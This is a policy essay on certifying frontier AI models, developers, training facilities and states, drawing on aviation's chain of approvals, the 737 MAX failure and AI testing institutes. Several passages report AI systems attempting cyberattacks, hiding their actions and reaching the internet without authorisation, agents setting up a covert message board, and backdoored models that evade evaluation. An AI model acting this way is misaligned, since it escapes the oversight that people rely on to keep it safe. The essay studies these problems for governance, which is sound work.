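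Exports are the exception, because Washington already has the strong legal tools for controlling chips that the IAIO's scheme would need. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries, which could affect a site like F. However, Lau and colleagues report that by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, 22 times as many as F holds. Nvidia has since stopped shipping its chips to China under that arrangement. The government makes these decisions for reasons of security and trade, regardless of how well the buyer's country regulates AI. An IAIO export rule would add that condition.

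### China in late 2026

China's government has more direct power over its AI companies than the US government has over its own. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists Chinese rules on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and AI agents. Lee and Hedlin write that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has recently required safety tests, traceable models and safeguards against loss of control. Officials from the regulator and the state planning commission have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

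China has no central AI safety agency with a specific mandate. The internet regulator shares oversight with the industry ministry, the science ministry, the planning commission and others. Some of these agencies lack technical expertise, and many of the best specialists work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced model or inspect its records.

An IAIO auditor would therefore find officials who could stop a release but might not recognise a dangerous model. Lee and Hedlin propose that the internet regulator set safety requirements while technical bodies develop and validate the tests. This arrangement could meet an international standard, provided the testers could demand access to models and the regulator had to act on their findings.

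Foreign auditors would also need proof that the rules work in practice. Visits to laboratories show that officials are paying attention, but B would want records of which models the officials examined and what the companies changed afterwards.

### The cost of a strict standard

If the IAIO applied a strict standard today, it might certify the EU and refuse the United States. Under the import rule, the EU would then have to ban the American models that its hospitals, banks and ministries use. It would almost certainly leave the scheme instead.

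The founding members would therefore want a standard low enough to admit every country whose products they need. A better approach would be to introduce the requirements in stages. The first certificate could require only a legal duty to report incidents and a regulator able to investigate them. After two or three years the IAIO could also require regulatory power over unreleased models, and later a register of chips. Trager and colleagues would similarly start with minimum standards and give states time before enforcement became a condition.

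### Grading 24 countries

The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, has already tried to grade national arrangements, in a November 2026 report on how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who also helped write the IAIO proposal.

The researchers graded each country on 22 indicators, such as its laws, its independent testing and its response to incidents, by answering 130 yes-or-no questions from public documents. The tiers, from highest to lowest, are S, A, B, C and D. To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of how officials handled an actual incident. The report gives no country an overall score or rank.

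The results fit the pattern seen in money laundering. Countries reached tier S or A in 51 per cent of grades for institutions and organisation, but only 34 per cent for technical safety and evaluation. Just six of the 24 countries reached those tiers for incident reporting, and five for controls on deploying AI systems.

Like the researchers, the IAIO could insist on records of enforcement rather than treat the adoption of a rule as proof that officials apply it. But the researchers' grades describe a country's overall preparedness, including the work of its companies and universities, while the IAIO would judge only the state. To reach tier S for testing, a country needs arrangements for safety assessments before release, along with published results from tests on particular models and AI systems. Those results can come from companies. D could therefore help A reach the highest grade by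 publishing the results of its own tests, even if A's regulator had never checked one.

Public documents are a weak basis for a certificate in other ways. A state that publishes little may still enforce a lot, and the researchers warn that finding no evidence of an arrangement does not prove that a country lacks one. The researchers also count some state and provincial laws, so a country can receive credit for rules that cover only part of its territory. The IAIO would need to read confidential enforcement files and question the regulators in person.

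### When a state passes and its developer does not

Suppose the IAIO certifies A, which has strict laws and a regulator with 200 engineers. D shows the regulator a version of M that answers 60 of the 500 virus questions correctly but secretly sells a version that answers 310 correctly. A's certificate does not protect the officials in B who relied on it.

Supporters can reply that the certificate guaranteed only that A would detect violations and act on them, not that every company in A would obey the law. If A's regulator discovered the switch within a month, stopped the sales and fined D heavily, A should keep its certificate. If a journalist discovered it and A did nothing, the IAIO should suspend the certificate. The IAIO should therefore review any certified state after a serious incident, without waiting for the next scheduled audit.

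This reply works better for aviation than for AI. A national aviation authority may oversee dozens of airlines and thousands of flights, so auditors can judge it by its record on many small faults. A may have only one frontier developer, D. The IAIO could look at smaller failures, such as late reports or missing test logs, but it would still judge A largely by how it treated D.

A virus made with M's help could kill people in B before A's regulator noticed anything wrong, and a fine afterwards would not help them. A also has less reason to be strict than a country regulating its airlines. That country's own citizens fly on those airlines, whereas D's exports bring money into A and some of the harm may fall abroad.

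B should therefore keep the right to refuse M even while it accepts A's certificate. Countries keep a similar right in aviation. After a Russian charter flight from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt crashed in 2015, Britain stopped all flights between Britain and the airport on its own authority. But B would need its own evaluators and some access to M to use this right wisely, and it had hoped the certificate would make both unnecessary.

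Conversely, D might be careful but lose its customers in B because A lost its certificate for ignoring another company's violations. That would give D a reason to lobby A for a stronger regulator, which is part of the scheme's purpose, but the lost business could ruin a small company in the meantime. The IAIO could let such a company apply for direct monitoring with its government's consent.

A national certificate is least useful if state B suspects that state A itself told developer D to cheat. The IAIO would then depend on enforcement files written by the officials under suspicion, and the 200 engineers could just as easily help D hide the dangerous version.

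## Certifying several objects at once

If State A's regulator helped Developer D hide a dangerous version of Model M, inspectors at Facility F might still find signs of it. F is in State C, so its chip records do not pass through A. A secret training run at F would leave unexplained compute use there even if all of A's enforcement files were false.

Supporters of combined certification argue from cases like this that nobody should have to choose a single object to certify, because each certificate covers something that another misses. Tests of M cover only the version that D hands over, but an audit of D could find other versions. Inspectors at F could check D's records, and the regulators in A and C could act on what the inspectors found. Outside tests of M would help show whether A's regulator was doing its job.

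The World Internet Conference also calls for closer links between tests of models, checks on companies' safety commitments and incident reports, because risks now arise from how models, tools and organisations interact as well as from a model's individual answers. Each party would be responsible for what it controls, so D would answer for M's weights and filter, F's operator for the chips, and a hospital in B for what it lets M do on the hospital's computers.

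### Aviation's chain of approvals

Civil aviation has combined certificates for decades. An airliner needs several approvals before it can carry passengers abroad, and different authorities may issue them. ICAO's *Airworthiness of Aircraft* (2022), the international minimum standard, covers the design, the manufacturer and the individual aircraft, while the airline needs a separate certificate.

| Approval | Who issues it | What the issuer checks | What the issuer relies on |
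|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate, for a design | The country of the company responsible for the design | Drawings, reports, inspections, and tests on the ground and in flight | Its own detailed safety code, which must meet ICAO's minimum |
| Production approval, for a manufacturer | The country of the manufacturer | The factory, its processes and its quality system | The approved design |
| Certificate of airworthiness, for one aircraft | The country that registers the aircraft | Whether this aircraft meets the design requirements and stays fit to fly | The type certificate and the manufacturer's records |
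| Air operator certificate, for an airline | The country where the airline has its main place of business | Crews, training, maintenance and management | The certificates of the airline's aircraft |

ICAO's audits of states sit above all four, though they end in published results and not in a certificate.

Suppose an airline in Kenya buys a plane that an American company designed and built. The FAA approves the design and the manufacturer. Kenya's authority registers the plane, issues its certificate of airworthiness and certifies the airline. Kenyan officials can accept the FAA's approval as evidence that the design is sound, without repeating the flight tests. The FAA's factory inspectors also don't reassess the design, but check that the company builds what the FAA approved. ICAO requires records that link each aircraft to the approved design.

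Some states also approve the company that designs aircraft, which makes it easier to approve each new design. An AI scheme could likewise certify D first and then give M a shorter review. ICAO also tells states to withhold approval from a design if they know or suspect that it has a dangerous feature, even one that no rule covers. Evaluators with this power could refuse to certify M because they suspected hidden behaviour, even though it had passed the virus test.

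The comparison is weakest for F. An aircraft factory builds hundreds of copies of a design, and any of them could have a manufacturing defect. F trains M once, and every copy of the weights is identical. The closest match to a production approval is a check that D gives its customers the version that evaluators tested.

### Mutual recognition

The duty to accept other countries' certificates comes from a 1944 treaty, which ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) reproduces with later amendments. Under Article 33, a state must recognise a foreign aircraft's certificate of airworthiness if the requirements it was issued under are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A Japanese airliner can therefore land in Canada without Canadian officials certifying it again.

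ICAO's rules on type certificates are not among those minimum standards, so a state may decide for itself whether a foreign design is safe. Most states accept the approval given in the country of design, because few have the engineers to repeat the work. The largest authorities have formalized this reliance in agreements. The FAA's *Order 8110.52* calls the exporting country's regulator the "certificating authority" and the importing country's the "validating authority". According to Sassofia (2026), an aviation training firm, the EU's regulator, EASA, relies on the American, Canadian and Brazilian authorities as far as it can, to avoid duplicating their work.

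Under the procedures between Britain and the EU, summarised in Sofema Online's *Considerations Related to Technical Implementation Procedures*, the importing authority decides how much to rely on the other authority based on that authority's experience, their past dealings, the complexity of the design and the applicant's past performance. As its confidence grows, it checks less.

ICAO learned to keep its international standards general. In 1956 it gave up the idea of certifying aircraft in a single ICAO category and adopted broad standards, which each state would fill in with its own detailed code. It also published detailed examples of how to comply, and treated a code that fell well below them as a violation. Most of these examples dated from 1957, and nobody updated them. ICAO dropped this approach in 1972, after concluding that progress was slow mainly because the examples were almost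 compulsory.

An AI body could do the same. It could require that no certified model give substantial help with a biological weapon, and leave the 500 virus questions and the limit of 75 to national authorities. State B would then have to judge whether A's test was strict enough. Judging the test would be harder than reading a score, but the body would not need every member's consent each time someone wrote a better test.

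### The Boeing 737 MAX

Several of aviation's checks failed together with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing applied for approval of the 737-8 MAX in June 2012, and the FAA granted it in March 2017. The FAA treated the plane as a new version of the original 737, which dated from 1967, so it amended the existing type certificate instead of issuing a new one. Under the American rule on changed products, Boeing had to show only that the parts it had changed, and anything those changes affected, met the safety requirements.

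The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined this approval in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It concluded that the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but neglected their combined effects. A certifier who compared each update of M only with the one before would similarly miss the combined effect of the updates.

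The 737 MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, so Boeing added an automatic function, MCAS, to keep the handling consistent, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more aggressive and extended it from high-speed turns to low-speed flight, but did not consistently update the safety assessments.

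The FAA might have noticed, but it had delegated a high share of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work, and the panel did not object to delegation itself. But the FAA office supervising Boeing was short of experienced engineers and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The panel also learned of signs of undue pressure on these employees.

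A separate FAA board assessed how much training pilots would need. By then the draft flight crew manual no longer described MCAS. The board was not fully aware of MCAS, so it could not judge what pilots had to learn about it.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add emergency procedures to the flight manual, and the planes kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. The German broadcaster DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the planes' noses down because of false readings from a single sensor.

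On 11 March 2019 China's regulator ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the Boeing 737 MAX, and EASA grounded it in Europe the next day. The FAA did not ground it in the United States until 13 March. The foreign regulators acted because there had been two similar crashes in five months, without waiting to prove that the FAA's approval had been wrong.

Before the crashes, other regulators had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing, so their approvals added little independent evidence. Suppose each of three authorities would miss a particular flaw one time in ten. If they examine the plane independently, all three will miss the flaw one time in a thousand. If two copy the third's answer, all three will miss it one time in ten. Likewise, four AI certificates that all depended on D's own test logs would be little better than one.

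China and the EU could use their right to refuse a foreign product within two days because everyone could see that two planes of the same type had crashed. B would find it harder to use this right against M, because if a criminal in B made a virus with M's help, officials might never learn which model he had used.

To help repair the damage, the FAA let foreign officials examine its work. The panel, which included China's regulator, spent two weeks reviewing certification documents held by Boeing. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the findings as a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among regulators. The agreements between the large authorities survived, but Sassofia writes that practice under them varies with geopolitics, appetite for risk and events such as the MAX grounding.

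### ICT4Peace's three layers

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (ICT4Peace Foundation, Geneva, July 2026), Stauffacher argues that bank regulation is a closer match for AI than aviation regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left the rest of banking regulation to each country. He proposes a similar division for AI, in three layers.

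The binding core would cover loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and the use of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply only to systems that were trained with more compute than a threshold set between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and that had also shown abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. States would negotiate the core in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would review the threshold at fixed intervals.

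A layer of voluntary technical cooperation would include shared test methods, common formats for incident reports, standards for documenting models, and mutual recognition of conformity assessments. The national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, would do most of this work. National governments would still decide everything else, including how people may use AI, what content is legal and which systems public bodies buy.

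Stauffacher sorts rules by how binding they are and does not propose a certificate for any of the four objects. In D's case, the core would set limits for M, and A would have to enforce them on D. The safety institutes of A and B could agree on how to test M and accept each other's results. B would still decide whether its hospitals may use M. F has no clear place in the plan, because Stauffacher sets a compute threshold but does not say who would check how much compute D used.

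Training M took 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so M would be above the threshold only if states chose the lower figure. F would need about 19 months at its usual speed to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. The condition about abilities is a bigger problem. If a competitor already sold a model that answered 300 of the virus questions correctly, M's 310 would not be well beyond the state of the art. D might then escape the binding rules even though M would be just as dangerous. A fixed limit, such as 75 correct answers, would avoid this.

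The plan would also make the limits binding but let states choose whether to accept test results. Aviation rules do roughly the reverse, since each state writes its own detailed code but must accept other states' certificates for individual aircraft. To support certification, the core would need to require agreed tests of the model, an audit of its developer and inspections of the training facility, and to say whose results states must accept. Stauffacher might object, because he thinks the core will hold only if it stays narrow, though it could still be narrow in the sense of applying to only a few companies.

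His most useful suggestion for a country like C is to reward countries that accept binding rules with access to the technology, such as help with adapting open models or a share in regional computing centres. He argues that most countries will reject the rules unless they get something in return. The NPT offered a similar bargain, and he warns that many poorer countries think the nuclear powers did not keep their side of it. C might open F to inspectors more willingly in exchange for computing time and trained engineers than under the threat of losing its chip supply.

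### When a certifier withdraws one certificate

Aviation has rules for what happens when an approval is suspended or revoked. A country that suspends the type certificate of an aircraft designed there must immediately notify other countries, explain the cause and recommend any action they should take. It must also keep looking after the safety of the planes already in service. If the company responsible for the design goes out of business or gives up its certificate, the country may revoke the certificate. Revocation ends the production approval for that type, and the remaining planes become "orphans" that do not meet ICAO's standards. A country may still issue an orphan a special certificate, but it is not valid for international flight.

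An AI scheme would need similar rules. In D's case they could work as follows.

| Certificate withdrawn | Example | Effect on the other certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | A stranger's question format raises M's virus score to 310 | D's and F's stand, but D's auditor asks why D missed the weakness and whether its other models share it |
| Developer D | An auditor finds that D concealed test results | The certifier suspends M's, because it depends on D to keep the filter on and report changes; F's stands |
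| Facility F | Inspectors cannot explain 10²⁶ FLOP | M's test results still hold; D's comes under review if D could have used the missing compute |
| State A | A's regulator ignored D's fraud | Certificates that A's regulator issued lose recognition abroad; those from an outside body stand while the body re-checks any evidence that came from A; F's stands, because C oversees F |

The effects differ because the certificates depend on one another in different ways. Suspending all of them whenever one failed could cut off hospitals in B from a safe model because a batch of chips was missing at F. But if one failure never affected the other certificates, B would go on trusting M's certificate after learning that D had lied. Every certificate should therefore list the facts its issuer took from the others, so that when one fails, a certifier can work out which others to suspend.

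Hospitals that already use M would be worse off than the owners of an orphan aircraft, who still have the plane, because M runs on servers that D controls. If D lost its certificate, B could give existing customers a few months to switch, while banning new uses and requiring closer monitoring. Aviation rules also let a company transfer a type certificate to another company, even one in another country. D could in theory transfer M's weights to a certified competitor, but A would be very unlikely to allow this if the competitor were in B.

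### Cost, duplication and gaps

D could afford all four certificates. Even if the whole set cost $9 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of its research budget. Finding enough trained people would be harder. The FAA still had too few specialists on the MAX after decades of experience, and AI certifiers would compete with developers, and with one another, for the same engineers. A new scheme should not launch all four certificates at once if that would make the examinations weak.

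Delay is a more serious problem. The FAA took four years and eight months to approve the MAX, while Hassabis would give evaluators up to 30 days with a model. But the certificates for D, F and A would each last for a set period, so only M would need a new review before release, and its reviewers could use the other certifiers' findings.

Mutual recognition would reduce duplicated work between countries, but some duplication is useful, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. B could accept most of A's results and repeat a few. Suppose A's testers ran 20 tests on M and B repeated three at random. If A had falsified five results, B would have a 60 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. If A had falsified only one, the chance would be 15 per cent. B should therefore always repeat the tests where a false result would hurt it most, such as the search for hidden behaviour that favours A, and choose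 the others at random.

Responsibility can also fall between certifiers, and adding certificates could make this worse. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function, and that information about it was spread across many of them. The panel also warned that meeting every rule does not necessarily make a complex product safe. ICAO's rule on suspected dangers could not help much here, because an authority cannot suspect a danger in a feature it barely knows about.

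A combined scheme could have missed the attack on Hugging Face in the same way. Model evaluators, facility inspectors and the developer's auditor could each have done their work correctly without anyone checking whether the agents could reach the internet.

To prevent this, the scheme could appoint a lead certifier for each developer, with access to the other certifiers' files. The lead certifier would keep a list of everything that one certificate depends on and another certifier should check. For M, the list would include that the filter stays on, that the weights stay on D's servers and that the test computers have no outside connection. Each item would have a named certifier and a date for the next check. The lead certifier would sign a statement that the list was complete, and B's officials could hold it responsible if M caused harm through a gap nobody had checked.

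## What evaluators must see and know for each kind of certificate

A lead certifier would need the expertise to understand the files on Developer D, and D would have to let a foreigner read them. How hard it is to meet these two requirements depends on what is being certified.

| Certificate for | What evaluators must see | What they must know | Where such experts work | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
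| Model M | M's answers, reasoning and actions; M with its filter off; the weights, or a way to train M further; a list of the versions in use | How to get the most out of a model; biology; cyberattacks | AI developers, testing institutes, government weapons and security departments | The weights; ways round M's safeguards; the testers' own questions |
| Developer D | Test logs, release decisions, incident and security records; models that only D's staff use; the staff themselves, in private interviews | Auditing, computer security and how frontier research works | Audit and security firms; former staff of developers | Training methods, research plans, weak points in D's security |
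| Facility F | The building, the chip inventory, power and network data, tenants' declared jobs | Chips, data-centre networks, electricity use | Chipmakers, cloud companies, arms-control bodies | F's capacity and how its tenants train models |
| State A | Laws, the regulator's budget and staff, licence refusals, enforcement files, original test results | Law and public administration, with enough engineering to judge a technical file | Regulators, law firms, bodies such as ICAO and the FATF | Whatever D's secrets appear in A's files |

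Evaluators assessing State A's regime could do most of their work in government offices. For the other three certificates, outsiders would have to use D's models, read D's records or visit Facility F. Developers have so far shown outsiders much less than the certificates in the table would require.

### What developers have let testers see

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says it has tested more than 30 advanced models. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies whose models the institute tests before wider release. The institute depends on the companies' cooperation because it has no power to compel them.

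The access has been useful. According to Eastern Eye, recent tests caught AI systems attempting cyberattacks, creating fake identities and hiding their actions without being told to. A tester who saw only the finished work could easily miss this. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests check whether the booking is correct, but the agent may have made a serious mistake along the way, which only a record of every step would reveal. M's evaluators would therefore need the full log of each task.

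The American centre has achieved less, at least in public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the published accounts of two developers' tests in July. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Access may not explain the difference, because the American centre has less money and fewer staff. In June the administration also stopped it from publishing its assessments, so it may have found weaknesses that have not been made public. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the government's export controls took the model offline, and its results seem to have had little influence on that decision.

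Private evaluators depend on the developers even more. AP notes that developers can limit these evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. D could give an evaluator that embarrassed it fewer permissions next time, or no contract. An international certifier would need a right of access that D could not withdraw.

Even in a developer's own country, some government agencies may have access to a model while others do not. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still could not use Mythos several weeks after its release. Whether "the US government" had examined the model would therefore have depended on which department was asked.

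Outsiders know least about what companies do with their models internally. In a later report on AI systems that carry out AI research, IFP listed the information policymakers would need, including how a company divides its compute between research and customers, how much better its internal models are than its public ones, and how often a person checks work that staff delegate to AI. No test of M would reveal any of this, and IFP found that US law requires companies to publish almost none of it. IFP also concluded that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

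METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in illustrates what outsiders can learn from internal evidence. Nobody could have discovered the agents' unauthorised message board by questioning the model afterwards.

### How long and how hard to look

Hassabis's 30-day review would give evaluators time to ask M the 500 virus questions, but they must also interpret the answers. According to IFP, they have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it reached an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. If each of M's 500 answers came with four pages of reasoning, one expert reading 100 pages a day would need 20 working days, which is nearly the whole review.

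M's score also depends on how well the evaluators set it up. A model does better with suitable tools and with software that breaks a long task into steps. Finding the best set-up takes experiments, and D's engineers have had months to run them. Evaluators who start from scratch could mistake a weakness in their own set-up for a limit on M's abilities.

They also need a large computing budget. The British institute warned in July that low-budget tests can lead governments to underestimate what a model could do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose M succeeds at breaking into a certain kind of network in 2 per cent of attempts. Evaluators would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts, and a 98 per cent chance in 200. If they made only ten, a criminal who made 200 could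 find an ability that they had missed. M's certificate should therefore state how many attempts the evaluators made and how much compute they used, and the criteria should set a minimum for both.

M's evaluators are under more time pressure than the others. Each extra week of testing delays M's release, so D and the customers in State B who are waiting for M will push for a quick answer. An audit of D or an inspection of F can run for months while D continues to sell its existing models.

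### Weights that nobody can read

Even with full access to the weights, evaluators could not determine whether M has hidden behaviour that favours A, which is one of the questions that matter most to B. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concluded that current techniques for understanding the inner workings of advanced models are too weak to verify them reliably to another party. IFP similarly calls testing for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret signal triggers, an open research problem. Evaluators could report that they had searched for a backdoor and found none, but they could not honestly certify that none existed.

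The board thinks outsiders can already check other claims, or will soon be able to. These include how much compute a developer used and for what, roughly where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its safety procedures. All of these concern how D made M and what D did with it. A hidden loyalty has to enter M somehow, probably through the training data or instructions that someone at D wrote. An auditor who could see who changed the data, and when, might have better evidence than an engineer with a copy of the weights.

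That evidence would be weak in the worst case, where A's government had ordered D to plant the behaviour, because the people who kept the records would be hiding it. B would then have to rely on private interviews, whistleblowers and its own tests of M.

### Money and people

Lee and Hedlin put annual funding at $15 million for the American testing centre and almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Both figures are sound, but the American one includes temporary money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the centre received $10 million for fiscal 2026, as in the two previous years. IFP also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. That fiscal year ended in September, and in November AP put the figure at $10 million.

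Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million, or $89 million at the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about six times what the American centre had with the loan, and almost nine times what it has without it. In July, Transformer put the British institute's staff at more than three times the American centre's.

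The funding gap between the British institute and the American centre may widen. In October the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of funding at the current rate. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for the American centre in 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the real need was closer to $100 million.

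IFP estimates that a full programme would cost at least $84 million a year for 184 staff. It budgets about $350,000 for each technical expert, including overheads. At that price, the centre's $10 million would pay for 28 experts and leave nothing for computers. At the same hearing, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector.

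The American centre has also lacked steady leadership. The White House removed a new director in April, four days after he started, and his successor resigned within months. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. This instability may deter experts who might otherwise spend two years in government before returning to industry.

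These sums cover one country's testing and standards work. An international body that certified models would have to hire people with the same skills from the same developers and institutes. Staffing the virus questions would be especially hard. IFP expects the American centre to write its tests on biological and other weapons with departments such as Homeland Security and Energy, because the experts work there. Those experts know state secrets, and few governments would lend them to an international organisation with staff from rival states.

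Inspectors at a training facility would need less specialized knowledge to count its chips, and could use instruments for much of the work, as the IAEA uses cameras and seals in nuclear inspections. Checking what the chips had computed would require specialists, as well as devices that engineers have not yet built.

D's auditors could come partly from accounting and security firms, which know how to trace a decision through an organisation's records. But the team must include someone who has worked on frontier models, because an accountant could confirm that D had run all 20 tests on its list, but it would take an engineer to see that the list left out the test M was most likely to fail.

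Evaluators of A's regime would be the easiest to find. ICAO and the FATF already send teams to judge how well governments enforce their rules, and many countries have lawyers and retired regulators who could do the same for AI. A few engineers would have to go with them to judge the regulator's technical work.

Evaluators need computing resources as well as knowledge. Lee and Hedlin write that Chinese companies, outside evaluators and government bodies all lack enough computing resources for testing, and they question whether any US government body has enough to run its own tests. An institute with excellent staff but few chips would have to test M on D's computers, where D could watch the institute's tests.

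### What inspectors could carry home

According to Trager and colleagues, secrets could leave D by two routes. Evaluators may learn them during their work, by accident, or by looking where they should not. They may also store records that somebody later copies, on site or through a cyberattack. An international body that examined every frontier developer would hold secrets from all of them, so spies would have good reason to attack it.

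Some of these secrets are small enough to remember. Trager and colleagues mention algorithms, ways of preparing data and hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training begins. If D had found an algorithm that made training ten times more efficient, an evaluator from B could remember the idea without copying a file, and a developer in B could then match M in 100 days with 4,000 chips instead of 40,000.

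Another danger is that evaluators learn of security weaknesses that others could exploit. A good tester leaves with a list of ways to get past M's filter that a criminal could use. An auditor who finds that D's former employees can still reach the weights has learned a way to steal them. D could fix both faults, but it would need time to do so before the certifier told anyone else, and B's officials would have to accept the delay.

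Even F's address and chip count might be sensitive. The UN board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal strategic information. A may not want B to know how much compute its companies have, or to have an address that B could target with missiles.

Testing can also leak information from B to A. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers involve information that bears on national security. If B's experts brought their own virus questions, A would learn which steps in making a weapon B considered most important. Bucknall and colleagues add that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly developed equipment. D should therefore inspect B's testing software before running it beside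 M's weights.

One of their examples of cooperation between rivals, the Open Skies Treaty, suggests a way to manage this. It let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft could carry only agreed sensors of limited resolution, and the country being observed had the right to inspect the plane before it took off. Evaluators could work similarly. A's engineers would read B's testing program before it ran, and the program would report only an agreed result.

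Confidential computing, a feature of the newest AI chips, can already do some of this. Both sides review the program, D supplies M and B supplies the questions, and each learns only the score, not what the other put in. The UN board warns that this protection would probably not withstand every attack a state could mount. For the most sensitive work it suggests jointly built data centres, as Harack and colleagues do. Experts disagree widely about whether stronger protection can be built into the chips themselves. The most optimistic estimate is that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars before production at scale, while the most pessimistic experts think it impossible.

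A score works well for certifying models and for some of the checks on training facilities, because a computer can produce it without showing anyone the evidence. It would not work for certifying developers. An auditor has to read minutes and interview staff to judge whether the head of safety could really have stopped a release, and no program can reduce that judgment to a pass or a fail. A developer certificate would therefore expose the most to a foreign auditor, but it would answer questions that no test of a model could.

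### Keeping foreign inspectors out of the labs

One of Trager and colleagues' main reasons for certifying states is to keep developers' secrets from leaking. Ensuring that advanced systems are safe will probably require access to the techniques used to build them, and they argue that these secrets would be likely to spread if an international body had that access. Under their plan, a state's regulator would act as a "firewall" between its developers and the International AI Organization (IAIO).

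They admit that the firewall has a gap, because the standards can reveal secrets too. Writing a good standard may take knowledge of the latest research. For example, the right compute threshold depends on the state of algorithms, since better ones let a developer do more with the same compute. If D's tenfold improvement were still secret, the right threshold might fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and A could explain the change to the IAIO only by revealing that the improvement existed. Even without an explanation, B's researchers would learn from a sudden cut that there was something to look for. A detailed standard on misuse has the same drawback, because it would have to describe the misuse.

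Trager and colleagues think evaluators' need for secret knowledge is a real but limited problem. Evaluators can check some standards without it, for example by testing whether a model will give instructions for a terrorist attack. A regulator can also estimate how efficient a developer's algorithms are from the compute it used and its model's test scores, without seeing the algorithms.

For the harder cases, Trager and colleagues suggest copying the procedures the IAEA adopted for handling national intelligence after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear sites. The agency had staff sign non-disclosure agreements, let only a few people see the material and punished breaches. Governments could also brief the director general in private. A state could use such a channel to recommend a new threshold. It could also recommend one without giving its reasons, though other states would then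 have less reason to adopt it. Trager and colleagues expect these procedures to help but not to solve the problem entirely. They also note that while a discovery remains in one country, it may be enough for the national regulator to know about it.

The firewall does not reduce the total access that someone must have. If the IAIO is to certify A without entering D's offices, A's regulator has to see everything the table lists for M and D, and C's regulator everything it lists for F. Both regulators need the engineers, the computers and the legal right to demand the evidence. The American centre has the engineers, but developers and other departments have no legal duty to listen to them. Many of China's best specialists have no power to demand access. In either country the IAIO would have little to examine on the other side of the firewall.

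An auditor from abroad would also need to know that the regulator reported honestly. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked staff at the American centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could change or mute the findings to suit the industry, while others think a closer link could give the centre more influence and money. The auditor could not tell from a press release which was happening, and would have to compare the engineers' original results with what the agency finally said.

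Those original results would contain D's secrets. A could black out the sensitive passages, but the more it blacked out, the less the IAIO could judge. As a compromise, A could let the IAIO choose several closed cases at random, all about models at least two years old, and read them in full. Most of the methods in them would have spread through the industry by then, so A would lose little by showing them. But the IAIO would be judging how well A's regulator worked two years earlier, on models much weaker than M.

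## How quickly each kind of certificate goes out of date

A certificate for State A that relied on two-year-old cases would be partly out of date on the day the IAIO issued it. The other certificates go out of date too, for three main reasons. The certified thing may change, as when Developer D retrains Model M. Circumstances may change, as when someone outside D publishes a way to bypass M's filter. Or the standard may become outdated, as when better algorithms let D train a dangerous model with too little compute to trigger the rules.

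| Certificate for | Main reason it goes out of date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | The certified thing changes | D replaces M, and the certificate describes a model that few customers still use |
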